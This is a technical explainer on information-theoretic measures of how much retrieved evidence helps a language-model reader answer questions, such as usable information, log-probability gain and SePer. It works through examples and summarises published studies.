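Xu and colleagues require every predictive family to have *optional ignorance*, meaning that a predictor may always disregard an input. Hewitt and colleagues' version covers several inputs. For any predictor in the family and any constant value of one of its inputs, the family must also contain a predictor that ignores that input and gives the same outputs as the first predictor does at that value. An ordinary neural network meets the requirement because training can set the weights on an input to zero.

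It follows that evidence can't have negative usable information. Let *f* be the best predictor from the question alone. It has a slot for evidence, which holds some constant, such as an empty string. By optional ignorance, the family also contains a predictor *f*′ that gives the same probabilities as *f* whatever text fills the slot. If we now put the real evidence in the slot, the average log loss of *f*′ is still *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*). But *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*, *E*) is the lowest loss that any member of the family can reach with the evidence, so it is no higher than the loss of *f*′. Hence

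*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*, *E*) ≤ *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*), and *I*ᵥ(*E* → *Y* | *Q*) ≥ 0.

The proof requires the freedom to switch from *f* to *f*′. Hewitt and colleagues give an example of a family without that freedom: networks whose first layer has fixed random weights. This layer mixes the inputs, and later layers may not be able to separate them again. A language model with fixed weights is not guaranteed to separate its inputs either, and irrelevant text can make its answers worse.

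The definitions also imply that evidence has exactly zero usable information if it is statistically independent of the question and the answer together. The harmless nonsense that left a strong reader scoring 90% on TriviaQA would therefore provide 0 bits. A larger family of predictors never has a higher entropy than a smaller one inside it, because there are more predictors to choose from.

The second property applies to the two entropies but not to the difference between them, so enlarging the family can raise or lower the value of the same evidence. Replacing the linear classifiers with neural networks raised the value of the second light switch from 0 bits to 1. Adding predictors that can multiply would lower the value of the worked solution to zero, because those predictors could compute the product without it.

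### Computation can create usable information

In Shannon's theory, the *data processing inequality* says that no calculation on a text can increase the information it carries about something else. This limits how well messages can be sent down a noisy line, but Xu and colleagues argue that it suits machine learning badly. Decrypting a document adds no Shannon information, but for a family of ordinary language-processing programs it raises the usable information about the document's topic from almost nothing to whatever the plain text offers. In the light-switch example, a helper that reads both positions and writes whether they match would raise the value of the evidence for a linear classifier from 0 bits to 1.

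Hewitt and colleagues make the same point about a language model's internal representations. A table that assigned each sentence a different arbitrary number would retain all the Shannon information in the sentences, as BERT's representation does, but nobody would expect a simple classifier to work equally well on both.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, found the same tension across machine learning. AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level, yet by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training algorithm are both short to write down. The output of a good pseudorandom generator also comes from a short program, yet it looks random to any observer with realistic computing power and no key. They conclude that the information in an object depends on who is observing it and with what resources. Their measure,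 epiplexity, has a different purpose, which is to measure how much structure a learner can absorb from training data, whatever the later task.

An evidence selector can therefore add usable information without finding new facts, for example by translating a passage, doing a calculation or joining two statements that the reader would have failed to connect. A selector that works out the answer and writes it down also scores very well, whether or not the text supports that answer.

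### Single questions, in bits

The definitions so far concern averages. To score individual items, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced *pointwise V-information*. With a question as the conditioning input, it is

log₂ *g*′[*q*, *e*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[*q*](*y*),

where *g* is the best predictor from the question alone and *g*′ the best from the question and evidence together. This has the same form as the log-probability gain of a single reader, except that *g* and *g*′ are usually different predictors. Its average over the data is the conditional usable information.

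The value depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and not on the distance between them.

| Gold answer's probability without evidence | With evidence | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 8 | 3 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.002 | −8.97 bits |

As in the Canberra example, the 3-bit gain may leave the predictor's top answer unchanged. The evidence behind the 0.08-bit gain halved the total probability of the wrong answers, from 0.10 to 0.05. Someone who relies on the system to avoid errors might value that more than the 3-bit gain.

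A single confident mistake can also dominate the average. The first three rows average 1.36 bits, and adding the fourth lowers the average to −1.22. Checking the individual values is therefore useful, especially on small test sets.

Particular items can have negative values without contradicting the proof above, because the best predictor minimises the average loss, not the loss on every item. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and the evidence points to the right one 90% of the time. The best predictor assigns a probability of 0.90 to whichever answer the evidence favours. When the evidence is right, the gain is log₂(0.90/0.50), or 0.85 bits. When it is wrong, the gain is log₂(0.10/0.50), or −2.32 bits. The average is 0.90 × 0.85 − 0.10 × 2.32, about 0.53 bits. No predictor could keep the gains and avoid the losses without information about which pieces of evidence were misleading.

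Wrong labels can also make the value negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues fitted BERT to CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists marked as grammatical or not, and listed the items with the lowest values. "Cynthia chewed", which CoLA marks as ungrammatical, had a value of −3.5 bits. The researchers suspect this label is wrong, since "chew" doesn't always need an object. A model can also predict correctly when the value is negative. If the input lowers the correct label's probability from 0.70 to 0.60, the value is −0.22 bits, but that label is still the most likely one.

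A pointwise value depends on the dataset as well as the item. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of the review "That was great!", which could come from a dataset of restaurant reviews or one of film reviews. The text and the label are the same, but the best predictors for the two datasets differ, so the number of bits may differ too. They also warn against calling the average over a subset of items the V-information of that subset, because the predictors were the best for the whole dataset. For example, the average over only the questions a reader got wrong without evidence is a legitimate statistic, but it is not guaranteed to be non-negative.

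### Taking out what a baseline already provides

Hewitt and colleagues devised the conditional measure to study what language models represent internally. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal representation of that word. Part of speech is often obvious from the word alone, so researchers used to train a second probe on a baseline and subtract its score from the first probe's score. The baseline was the *word embeddings*, which represent a word identically in every sentence.

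That subtraction can be misleading. For example, a representation might encode the part of speech only for words whose use depends on context, such as "run". Ambiguous words are fairly rare, so this representation would score below the embeddings, even though all its information is new. Comparing a reader that sees only the passage with one that sees only the question would be the same mistake, because it penalises the passage for not repeating the question.

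Conditional probing compares two probes that both receive the baseline embedding. One also receives the representation under study, while the other receives a string of zeros in its place. The difference between their log losses estimates the conditional usable information in the representation. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes throughout.

They applied the method to RoBERTa, a language model with an embedding layer and twelve layers above it. With conditioning, the part-of-speech information beyond the embeddings falls only slightly, from 0.226 bits at layer 4 to 0.219 at layer 12. Simple subtraction gives a larger fall, from 0.219 to 0.175, because most of what the upper layers lose is information that the embeddings already supply. In ELMo, an older model, conditioning shrank the gap between the two upper layers from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Conditioning did not change the trends for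 sentiment or for the names of people and places.

Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the same idea to tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full text of a tweet gave BERT 0.724 bits about the label. When the researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. To test whether these words mattered only because they made a tweet sound negative, the researchers gave both predictors the tweet's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and added the offensive words to one of them. The words contributed 0.482 bits beyond sentiment, almost as much as on their own.

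Because each quantity is a difference between entropies, the missing 0.008 bits is the information about the label that the words share with sentiment. The researchers conclude that the words' predictive power does not come from sentiment. However, the sentiment labels came from an off-the-shelf classifier with only three outputs, and a finer measure of tone might have overlapped more with the words.

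The numbers are also specific to BERT. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the analysis with DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2. The tweets gave that model 0.649 bits of usable information, and a list of offensive words gave it 0.563 bits. Offensive words therefore accounted for about 87% of that information for DistilGPT2, compared with 68% for BERT, though the two analyses may have used different word lists.

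### Where the reader's prior knowledge sits

The formula for conditional usable information conditions on the question and accounts for the reader's prior knowledge only through the predictor family. For example, the question "What is the capital of Australia?" does not contain the fact that the capital is Canberra. If a reader model has that fact, it is stored in the model's weights, which the theory treats as part of the predictors in the family. A family whose predictors encode more of the relevant facts has a lower *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*), so the evidence has less to add.

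Experiments differ slightly from this picture. In theory, the family often consists of every possible setting of a network's weights, including settings that nobody will ever find. In practice, researchers start from a pretrained model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on the dataset. The settings they reach depend on the pretrained weights, so prior knowledge enters through those weights.

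Fine-tuning also adds knowledge. The no-evidence predictor trains on questions and gold answers from the same source as the test, so it can learn any pattern in them that helps it predict the answers. If 60% of the answers in a dataset are "yes", a predictor fitted to the dataset might give "yes" a probability of 0.60 on a question where an existing reader gives it 0.30. If evidence raises both probabilities to 0.90, the gain is 1.58 bits for the existing reader and 0.58 bits for the fitted predictor. The 1-bit difference is what the fitted predictor learned from the dataset.

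This effect can be large on SNLI. A hypothesis should carry little information about whether an unseen premise supports it, yet BERT gained over half a bit from hypotheses alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute this to artefacts of how people wrote the hypotheses. A reader never trained on SNLI would not have learned those habits of phrasing. Fine-tuning can also teach the reader facts that the training and test questions share. Yang and colleagues removed this overlap from their test sets.

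A fitted comparison therefore measures what evidence adds for a predictor already trained on the dataset. This is useful for finding out what a dataset tests. It also avoids the formatting problem with exact match, because both predictors learn the format of the gold answers in training, so the measured gain from evidence doesn't include learning the format. Someone choosing passages for a particular deployed reader needs a different quantity. That reader has not been trained on the dataset, so a passage can give it new information that the fitted predictor already learned in training.

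### Estimating the two terms

Ethayarajh and colleagues set out the usual procedure as an algorithm, which requires only two rounds of fine-tuning. For question answering, the researcher trains one copy of the model on questions with an empty string in place of the evidence, and another on questions with the evidence. Both copies then assign probabilities to the gold answers on held-out items from the same source. The estimate is the average difference in log₂ probability, and its standard error is calculated from the individual differences, as with paired accuracy scores.

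Held-out data matter more for estimating usable information than for measuring accuracy. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the end, test accuracy was only slightly below its peak, but the estimated information was at its lowest. The models had become less certain of the right labels on test items well before they began choosing wrong ones.

Imperfect training can make the estimate too high or too low. A fitted predictor's true average loss cannot be below the family's minimum, so training failures tend to make both entropies look too high. If the predictor with evidence is harder to train, perhaps because its inputs are much longer, the evidence will look less useful than it is. If the predictor without evidence is undertrained, the evidence will look more useful than it is. An estimate can even be negative when the true value is zero.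 Zhang, Behzad and colleagues therefore treat estimates below 0.01 bits as zero, and they suggest adjusting that threshold to the application.

Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error for unconditional usable information. If all log-probabilities lie between −*B* and *B*, then with a probability of at least 1 − 2*δ* the estimate from *N* items is within

4*R* + 2*B*√(2 log(1/*δ*) / *N*)

of the true value. *R* is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the family can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Halving the error guarantee therefore takes about four times as much data. The guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. With *B* = 10 nats, 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.54 nats, or 0.78 bits, which is more than the offensive words were worth. The bound covers the worst case, and actual errors are usually much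 smaller, but it can't certify a gain of a few hundredths of a bit.

For long answers, one must also choose whether to measure information per token or per answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues worked with datasets that have a few fixed labels and left open-ended text to future work. For longer outputs, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues average the log-probability over the answer's tokens. This gives bits per token, which are not directly comparable to bits per answer. For example, a gain of 0.2 bits per token over a ten-token answer is 2 bits in total.

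Even an accurate estimate is hard to interpret without knowing how much there was to gain. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small networks to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, and probed them for a quantity that describes the studies' total precision. Garg measured the gain beyond a baseline, the sampling error that each study reported, as a share of variance explained. This measure corresponds to conditional usable information for predictors with bell-curve errors. When the simulated data changed, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the most that a probe could have gained from the complete input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The networks' representations captured about 95% of the available gain in both cases.

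Log loss on a fixed set of answers cannot go below zero, so *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*) is the most information that any evidence can add. A gain of 0.3 bits is three quarters of this maximum if *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*) is 0.4 bits, but only a tenth if it is 3 bits. Dividing the gain by the maximum makes results from different datasets easier to compare, although the ratio becomes unstable when the maximum is close to zero.

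Garg also tested a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. The baseline recorded where each player had placed discs and ignored flips. When a linear probe had to label squares black, white or empty, adding the network's internal state changed the probe's accuracy by −0.001, which is estimation error around zero. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose by 0.180. The board positions were the same in both tests, but linear probes could use the network's information only with the second set of labels.

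### Measuring Etsy listings for machine readers

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied the unconditional measure to over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, to test whether listings had become more informative to AI shopping agents since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GPT-5-mini served as the agent, reading each listing and deciding whether to select it or pass. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B to predict that decision, once from the listing's text and once with no input. They trained separate pairs of predictors for listings from before and after the release, so that each pair was tested on listings from the same period it was trained on.

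Half the decisions in the balanced data were "select", so the maximum is 1 bit. Earlier listings contained 0.645 bits about the agent's decision, and later ones contained 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the remaining 0.355. This means the geometric mean probability that the fitted model gave to the agent's actual decision rose from about 0.78 to 0.86. Adjusting for price, reviews and similar factors reduced the increase in information to 0.117 bits. Rewriting older listings with GPT-5-mini added only 0.018 bits, so a general shift towards AI-written prose seems unlikely to explain the increase.

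For human readers, the change estimated from a survey was −0.015 bits, with a 95% interval from −0.044 to 0.014. Participants themselves estimated how well someone could predict their choices from a listing, which is a much more subjective measure than a model's log loss.

The "gold answer" in this study is another model's decision, and nobody checked whether that decision was good. More usable information means that the decision became easier to predict from the text, which could be because attractive products became easier to select or because poor ones became easier to reject. Frey and Ethayarajh assume that Llama is a fair substitute for agents they could not fine-tune. They also assume that fine-tuning found the best predictor in the family, which no one can verify for a network of that size. Usable information still increased when they repeated the analysis with other models in both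 roles. Because the data are observational, they do not claim that ChatGPT caused the increase.

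## How is the gain measured with a fixed language model as the reader?

To measure how evidence affects a reader model already in use, researchers usually keep its weights fixed and change only the prompt. Fine-tuning a pair of predictors instead takes time and produces models that nobody will deploy.

Suppose the question is who sings "Does He Love You" with Reba McEntire, and the gold answer is Linda Davis. The researcher writes two prompts with the same instructions and question, and adds the evidence to one of them. The researcher then appends the gold answer to each prompt and records the probability the reader assigns to each answer token, given the correct tokens before it. This technique is called *teacher forcing*. Without the evidence, "Linda" might get 0.04 and "Davis" 0.50, so the whole answer gets 0.02. With the evidence, the two tokens might get 0.80 and 0.95, so the whole answer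 gets 0.76. The log-probability gain is log₂(0.76/0.02), or 5.25 bits, of which 4.32 come from the first name and 0.93 from the surname. The researcher averages the gains over all the questions and calculates a paired standard error. There is no prediction noise because the reader doesn't sample an answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, use this procedure while training search agents. A frozen copy of the agent scores the gold answer from a prompt that contains only the question and the documents found so far. The prompt leaves out the agent's reasoning and search queries because the agent could otherwise raise the score by hinting at likely answers without finding anything. The researchers remove duplicate documents and sort the rest so that the same set always gets the same score. After each batch of questions,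 the updated agent replaces the frozen copy.

When passages arrive in sequence, their gains add up to the overall gain, because each is measured from the log-probability reached after the previous passage. In an illustration by Wang and colleagues, the gold answer's log-probability per token rises from −8 to −4 after the first search, falls to −7 after the second and stays there after the third. The gains are therefore +4, −3 and 0, for a total of +1. The credit each search gets still depends on the order of the searches.

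### Why the average can be negative

The proof that conditional usable information can't be negative relied on optional ignorance, the ability to switch to a predictor that ignores the evidence. A single frozen reader is the only predictor in its family, so optional ignorance fails and even the average gain can be negative.

For a frozen reader, the average gain is

*I*(*E*; *Y* | *Q*) + (mismatch without evidence − mismatch with evidence).

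The first term is Shannon's conditional mutual information. The *mismatch* is the reader's extra log loss because its probabilities differ from the true ones. If every question has only one gold answer, the first term is zero, and the whole gain comes from the evidence correcting the reader's errors. If the evidence makes those errors worse, the gain is negative.

Overconfidence can have the same effect when the evidence is informative. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and the evidence favours the right one 70% of the time. The reader gives each answer 0.50 without the evidence, and gives 0.95 to whichever answer the evidence favours. Its average gain is

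0.70 × log₂(0.95/0.50) + 0.30 × log₂(0.05/0.50) ≈ −0.35 bits.

A predictor that gave the favoured answer a probability of 0.70 would gain 0.12 bits from the same evidence. That evidence raises the frozen reader's accuracy from 50% to 70%.

In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced fine-tuning with two prompts to GPT-3. One contained a few solved examples and the test item, and the other contained the same labels with all the items left blank. On CoLA, the grammar dataset, GPT-3 judged 72% of sentences correctly. The average gain was 1.16 bits for those sentences and −7.68 bits for the ones it misjudged, which implies an overall average of about −1.3 bits. The implied averages for three other datasets are positive, between 0.1 and 0.9 bits. Doubtful labels may explain some of the losses on CoLA. For example, "John wrote books" scored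 −11.26 bits, and CoLA marks it as unacceptable.

The scores also depended on the solved examples in the prompt. When Lu and colleagues changed the examples, the old and new scores for the same items had a median correlation of 0.71, but the correlation was below 0.3 in 23% of comparisons. They call the estimates stable because the averages did not differ significantly between sets of examples. But individual scores can change a good deal even when the average does not, so anyone ranking single passages should try several prompts.

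Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret a negative pointwise value for a fitted predictor as a sign that the model would have done better to predict the most common label than to use the input. For a frozen reader, a negative value means only that the gold answer became less probable when the evidence was added. The evidence may be false, the reader may have misread true evidence, the longer prompt may have changed the format of the reader's answer, or the gold answer may be wrong. If the average is negative, this reader has a lower log loss without the evidence, but another reader might still benefit from it.

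Large losses are common. *InfoGain-RAG* (2025) used Qwen2.5-7B to score documents retrieved for 110,000 TriviaQA questions by the change in the gold answer's probability, adjusted for length. About 70,000 question-document pairs had a gain above 0.5, 150,000 had a loss greater than 0.2, and 1.2 million had a change of less than 0.05 in either direction. The lower cut-off for losses accounts for some of the imbalance. Also, when a reader already gives many of the gold answers a high probability, those probabilities can fall much further than they can rise.

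### One model for both conditions

The frozen-reader gain has a close ancestor in machine translation. The English word "it" becomes *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on the gender of a noun that may be in an earlier sentence. A translation system can accept earlier sentences as context and still ignore them. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, introduced *conditional cross-mutual information* to measure how much a system uses them. For a source sentence *X*, its reference translation *Y* and the context *C*, it is

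CXMI(*C* → *Y* | *X*) = *H*₁(*Y* | *X*) − *H*₂(*Y* | *X*, *C*).

Here *H*₁ is the average log loss of a model that translates without context, and *H*₂ is that of a model that translates with it. Both are *cross-entropies*, computed from a particular model's probabilities rather than the true ones or those of the best model in a family, so the result can be negative.

The formula allows two different models, but Fernandes and colleagues used one for both conditions. Two models might differ in architecture, training or random seed, and the score would mix those differences with the effect of the context. The researchers varied the number of earlier sentences at random during training, so that the model learned to translate with and without them. A model trained only with context might translate badly without it because the input was unfamiliar, which would make the context look more valuable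 than it was. The same could happen with a reader fine-tuned only on questions with passages.

The models were small translation networks, so the findings are mainly of historical interest. For models trained from scratch, the first sentence of context brought the largest gain and further sentences added little. Extra source-language sentences sometimes reduced the gain. Earlier target-language sentences were slightly more useful than source-language ones, which a larger pretrained model barely used.

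The researchers also compared the gain on each sentence with a test in which the model had to choose between a correct translation and a copy with an error, such as the wrong pronoun. They recorded whether context repaired the answer, turning a wrong choice into a right one. The correlation between repair and the log-probability gain was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French. These correlations are modest, perhaps because the gain covers every word of the sentence, while the choice often depends on just one.

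*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) calculated the gain for each word. Across 14 language pairs, the words that gained most included pronouns, polite forms of address and verb forms. In question answering, the same breakdown can show whether evidence made the crucial name in the answer more probable or only the words around it.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Teacher forcing scores one exact string, but a reader may express the same answer in many ways. *SePer* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025), short for "semantic perplexity", estimates how probable the right answer is in any wording. The reader writes ten answers to a question, and the probability of each is recorded. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text entails another, then groups the answers that entail each other. The reader's belief in the right answer is the total probability of the answers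 in the group that matches the gold answer. The gain is this belief with the retrieved text in the prompt minus the belief without it. Despite the method's name, the calculation involves no logarithm. A "soft" version gives partial credit to answers that nearly match.

The entailment model's judgments of which answers were equivalent closely matched human judgments, with F1 scores between 91% and 99%. To validate the whole method, Dai and colleagues used datasets in which human annotators had marked the relevant passages. On single-passage datasets, they assigned a value of 1 to relevant passages and 0 to the others. On multi-hop datasets, they divided the value equally among the necessary passages. The table shows how closely three scores for Llama 2-7B correlated with those values. Each score is the difference between the results with and without the passage, and ROUGE measures word overlap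 with the gold answer.

| Score | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | SQuAD | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.454 | 0.197 | 0.422 | 0.392 | 0.298 |
| ROUGE | 0.691 | 0.443 | 0.808 | 0.578 | 0.489 |
| SePer (soft) | 0.769 | 0.533 | 0.905 | 0.660 | 0.559 |

SePer did best on every dataset. However, the human labels record relevance, which can differ from usefulness to Llama 2. The researchers removed the questions that Llama 2 could already answer, where a relevant passage is most likely to be useless. Dividing the value equally among the passages of a multi-hop question also ignores that passages can be more useful together than separately. The comparison left out the gold answer's log-probability gain, so it doesn't show whether the sampling and grouping improve on teacher forcing.

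Ten samples were enough for these tests, since the correlation was less than 1% higher with twenty.

### When accuracy and probability disagree

In one example from Dai and colleagues, the question is whether the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion are in the same neighbourhood, and the correct answer is "no". Without any passages, the reader answered "yes" ten times out of ten. It answered "no" twice with the passage about the mosque, three times with the passage about the mansion, and seven times with both. The corresponding SePer scores are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70. The most common answer is still wrong after either passage alone, so a score based on that answer would show no gain from either one. Dai and colleagues treat the small gains as credit for partial information, which is plausible here. But on a yes-or-no question, anything that makes a confidently wrong reader less certain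 will have the same effect.

These constructed cases compare the measures. Accuracy here depends on the reader's most probable answer.

| Case | Gold answer's probability | Strongest wrong answer | Accuracy gain | Probability gain | Log-probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief rises, answer stays wrong | 0.02 → 0.30 | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 3.91 bits |
| Answer flips on a tiny change | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.49 → 0.47 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 bits |
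| Belief rises in an answer already given | 0.60 → 0.95 | 0.30 → 0.03 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.66 bits |
| Answer goes from negligible to improbable | 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0 | 0.01 | 6.64 bits |

If the reader samples its answers instead, the probability of the gold answer is the expected rate at which the reader gives it, as Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. The gain in probability is therefore the expected gain in accuracy. SePer estimates roughly this quantity, with a looser rule for matching answers. In the third case, accuracy would rise from 60% to 95% with sampling but would not change at temperature zero.

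The fourth case shows what the logarithm adds. The evidence made the gold answer a hundred times as probable. Users would notice almost no difference, but the increase might help someone training a selector on hard questions.

Accuracy and log-probability can also rank models in opposite orders. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers after reasoning, and fine-tuned another to predict the answer directly. On the mathematics problems of DeepScaleR, the first copy answered 38.3% correctly and the second 11.5%. But the gold answers had an average log-probability of −2.38 nats per token for the first copy and −0.76 for the second. When a model is going to answer wrongly anyway, training for correctness alone has little effect on whether it gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 or practically zero, but log loss penalizes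 the lower probability much more. A reader trained this way may therefore have large log-probability gains and losses that barely affect its answers.

### Several wordings and long answers

Evidence can shift the reader's probability from one wording of an answer to another, even when the reader would have answered correctly without it. Suppose the reader gives "United States" a probability of 0.60 and "USA" 0.30, and a passage that uses the abbreviation changes these to 0.10 and 0.85. The measured gain is negative if the researcher scores "United States" and positive if the researcher scores "USA".

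| Scoring rule | Without evidence | With evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "United States" only | 0.60 | 0.10 | −2.58 bits |
| "USA" only | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1.50 bits |
| Most probable accepted wording | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.50 bits |
| Sum of accepted wordings | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.08 bits |

Summing the probabilities of all accepted wordings is the best choice if the list is complete, because the sum is the probability that the reader answers correctly. Each wording must include a marker for the end of the answer. Otherwise, the probability of "Peter" would also include longer answers such as "Peter Bergmann". Wang and colleagues score only the accepted wording with the fewest tokens, which takes little compute but is prone to this problem. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the most probable accepted wording, which reduces the error but doesn't remove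 it.

Raw probabilities favour short answers because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), this bias led a model to choose shorter labels far too often, and one common correction overshot and favoured longer ones. The bias matters most when a reader chooses between options of different lengths. A log-probability gain compares the same answer with and without the evidence, so most of the length penalty cancels out.

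The remaining choice is between bits per answer and bits per token, which changes how much each question counts. If evidence adds 3 bits to a one-token name, the gain is 3 bits per token when the gold answer is the name alone, but 0.3 when it includes nine other, predictable tokens. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens near the end of a response tend to have higher log-probabilities than those near the beginning. Late tokens therefore often have little room to gain, and a wordy gold answer will make the evidence look weaker per token.

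Some researchers change the formula to limit the influence of single tokens. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) prefer the mean of the token probabilities to their product, because an unlikely token may only be a synonym that the reader would not have chosen. In their example, an answer has three tokens, two with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.90. Raising the third token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. When they trained a model to reason, its accuracy on the science problems of TheoremQA was 55.4% with the mean as the reward and 33.5% with the product. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found little difference between the two rewards on the short answers of MATH and DeepScaleR when the model always chose its most probable tokens.

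A score can work well as a reward but measure information poorly. If the first token is the one that separates Canberra from Sydney, a probability of 0.01 for that token means the reader almost never gives the right answer, even if the mean token probability is 0.54. *InfoGain-RAG* smooths the probabilities of neighbouring tokens and gives the first few tokens a different weight. The resulting score may rank documents well, but it isn't the probability of an answer, so differences between scores can't be converted into bits.

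### Readers that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Scoring the gold answer immediately after the question measures how such a model would perform without that reasoning. Evidence may look useless in this test if the model needs several steps to use it. Evidence may also look more useful than it is if the model could have recalled or worked out the answer by reasoning without it.

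The appropriate probability is the average of *p*(*y* | *q*, *e*, *z*) over the chains of reasoning *z* that the reader would write. The researcher samples several chains with the evidence and several without, appends the gold answer to each, and averages the answer's probability in each condition. The researcher must take the logarithm after averaging because, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out, averaging the logarithms underestimates the true value.

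That error doesn't cancel in the subtraction. Suppose that without evidence, half the chains give the gold answer a probability of 0.90 and half give it 0.001. With evidence, every chain gives it 0.45. The average probability is about 0.45 in both conditions, so the true gain is almost zero. Averaging the logarithms gives −5.06 bits without evidence and −1.15 with it, an apparent gain of 3.9 bits.

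Using too few chains has a similar effect. For the Qwen model trained to reach correct answers on DeepScaleR, the estimate was −3.55 nats per token with one chain per question and −2.38 when averaged over 32. Even with 32 chains, the estimate is somewhat too low on average. Sampling chains also brings back the prediction noise that teacher forcing avoided.

### Choosing a measure

Accuracy gain is usually the best measure for deciding whether a deployed system should use some evidence, because the system's users see answers, not probabilities. It also works when a provider does not reveal token probabilities, and it needs no changes when the model reasons before answering. Its main weakness is that detecting even a large effect on a single question can take dozens of sampled answers.

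The log-probability gain is often more practical for comparing individual passages, provided that the reader answers directly and the gold answers are short and have few accepted wordings. A few confident errors can dominate the mean, so researchers should also report the median. Log-probability also works better than plain probability for long reference answers, because the reader has almost no chance of producing their exact wording. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models on long mathematical proofs, the plain probability was too small for the models to learn anything from it, but log-probability still worked as a reward.

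SePer suits short answers that a reader might word in many ways. No single question can dominate its average, because each score lies between −1 and 1. SePer requires twenty sampled answers per question and an entailment model, which sometimes makes mistakes. Ten samples will also usually miss an answer whose probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01.

These methods all need a gold answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) instead measures how documents change the reader's confidence in its own output. A persuasive false passage can also raise that confidence, so gold answers are better where they exist.

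## What should the reader see in place of the evidence?

Every gain is a difference between two conditions. In most examples so far, the comparison condition was a prompt with the question and no evidence. Researchers also replace the evidence with random documents or ordinary search results, or hide it from a reader that has already begun to reason about it. This choice can greatly change the measured gain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the human-chosen passages raised Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions by 34 points over no evidence, but by only 12 points over ordinary search results.

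| Comparison condition | What stays the same | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Question and instructions | Length and layout of the prompt |
| Random documents | Also the approximate length and layout | How much the substitute text disturbs the reader |
| Low-ranked documents from the same search | Also part of the topic | The substitute may contain hints or rival answers |
| Ordinary search results | Length, layout and topic | The substitute often contains the answer |
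| Evidence deleted, reader's reasoning kept | Question and everything the reader wrote | The reasoning may repeat the evidence |
| Attention to the evidence blocked | Every token and its position | The reader has to work in a way it never did in training |

An empty context is the standard test of what a model knows by itself, according to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024). It is also the natural baseline for counting the questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it, as *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) does for a range of models.

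If the reader sees ordinary search results in place of the evidence, the comparison shows whether a selector does better than the system it would replace. Jiang and colleagues' s3 uses this comparison in its reward, which they call Gain Beyond RAG. A gain of zero here may mean both sets of documents contained the answer, so it doesn't show that the evidence was uninformative.

Deleting a passage may not remove its information once the reader has written some reasoning. Suppose the reader found in a passage that a tower opened in 1889 and wrote the date in its reasoning. If a researcher deletes the passage but keeps the reasoning, the reader will probably still answer "1889", and the passage will appear to have contributed nothing. *Search-G1* (2026) keeps the reasoning in its main deletion test and adds a stricter check that removes it too. *LOTAPO* (2026) replaces a whole search, including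 the query and the results, with a fixed marker. Later searches can still reflect the replaced one, because the agent wrote them after reading its results.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) avoids this problem by removing one of ten documents and rerunning the agent from that point, so its later reasoning and searches can change too. This captures the document's whole effect, but each document requires a new run, or several if the agent samples its output.

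### Measuring a search against random documents

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, used random documents to reward individual searches. Their agent writes a query, reads the top three documents, summarises them, and then either searches again or answers. Let *h* be everything in the prompt up to and including the current query, *d* the documents that the search returned and *s* the agent's summary of them. The gain from the search is

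log *p*(*y* | *h*, *d*, *s*) − (1/*N*) Σⱼ log *p*(*y* | *h*, *d*ⱼ, *s*ⱼ).

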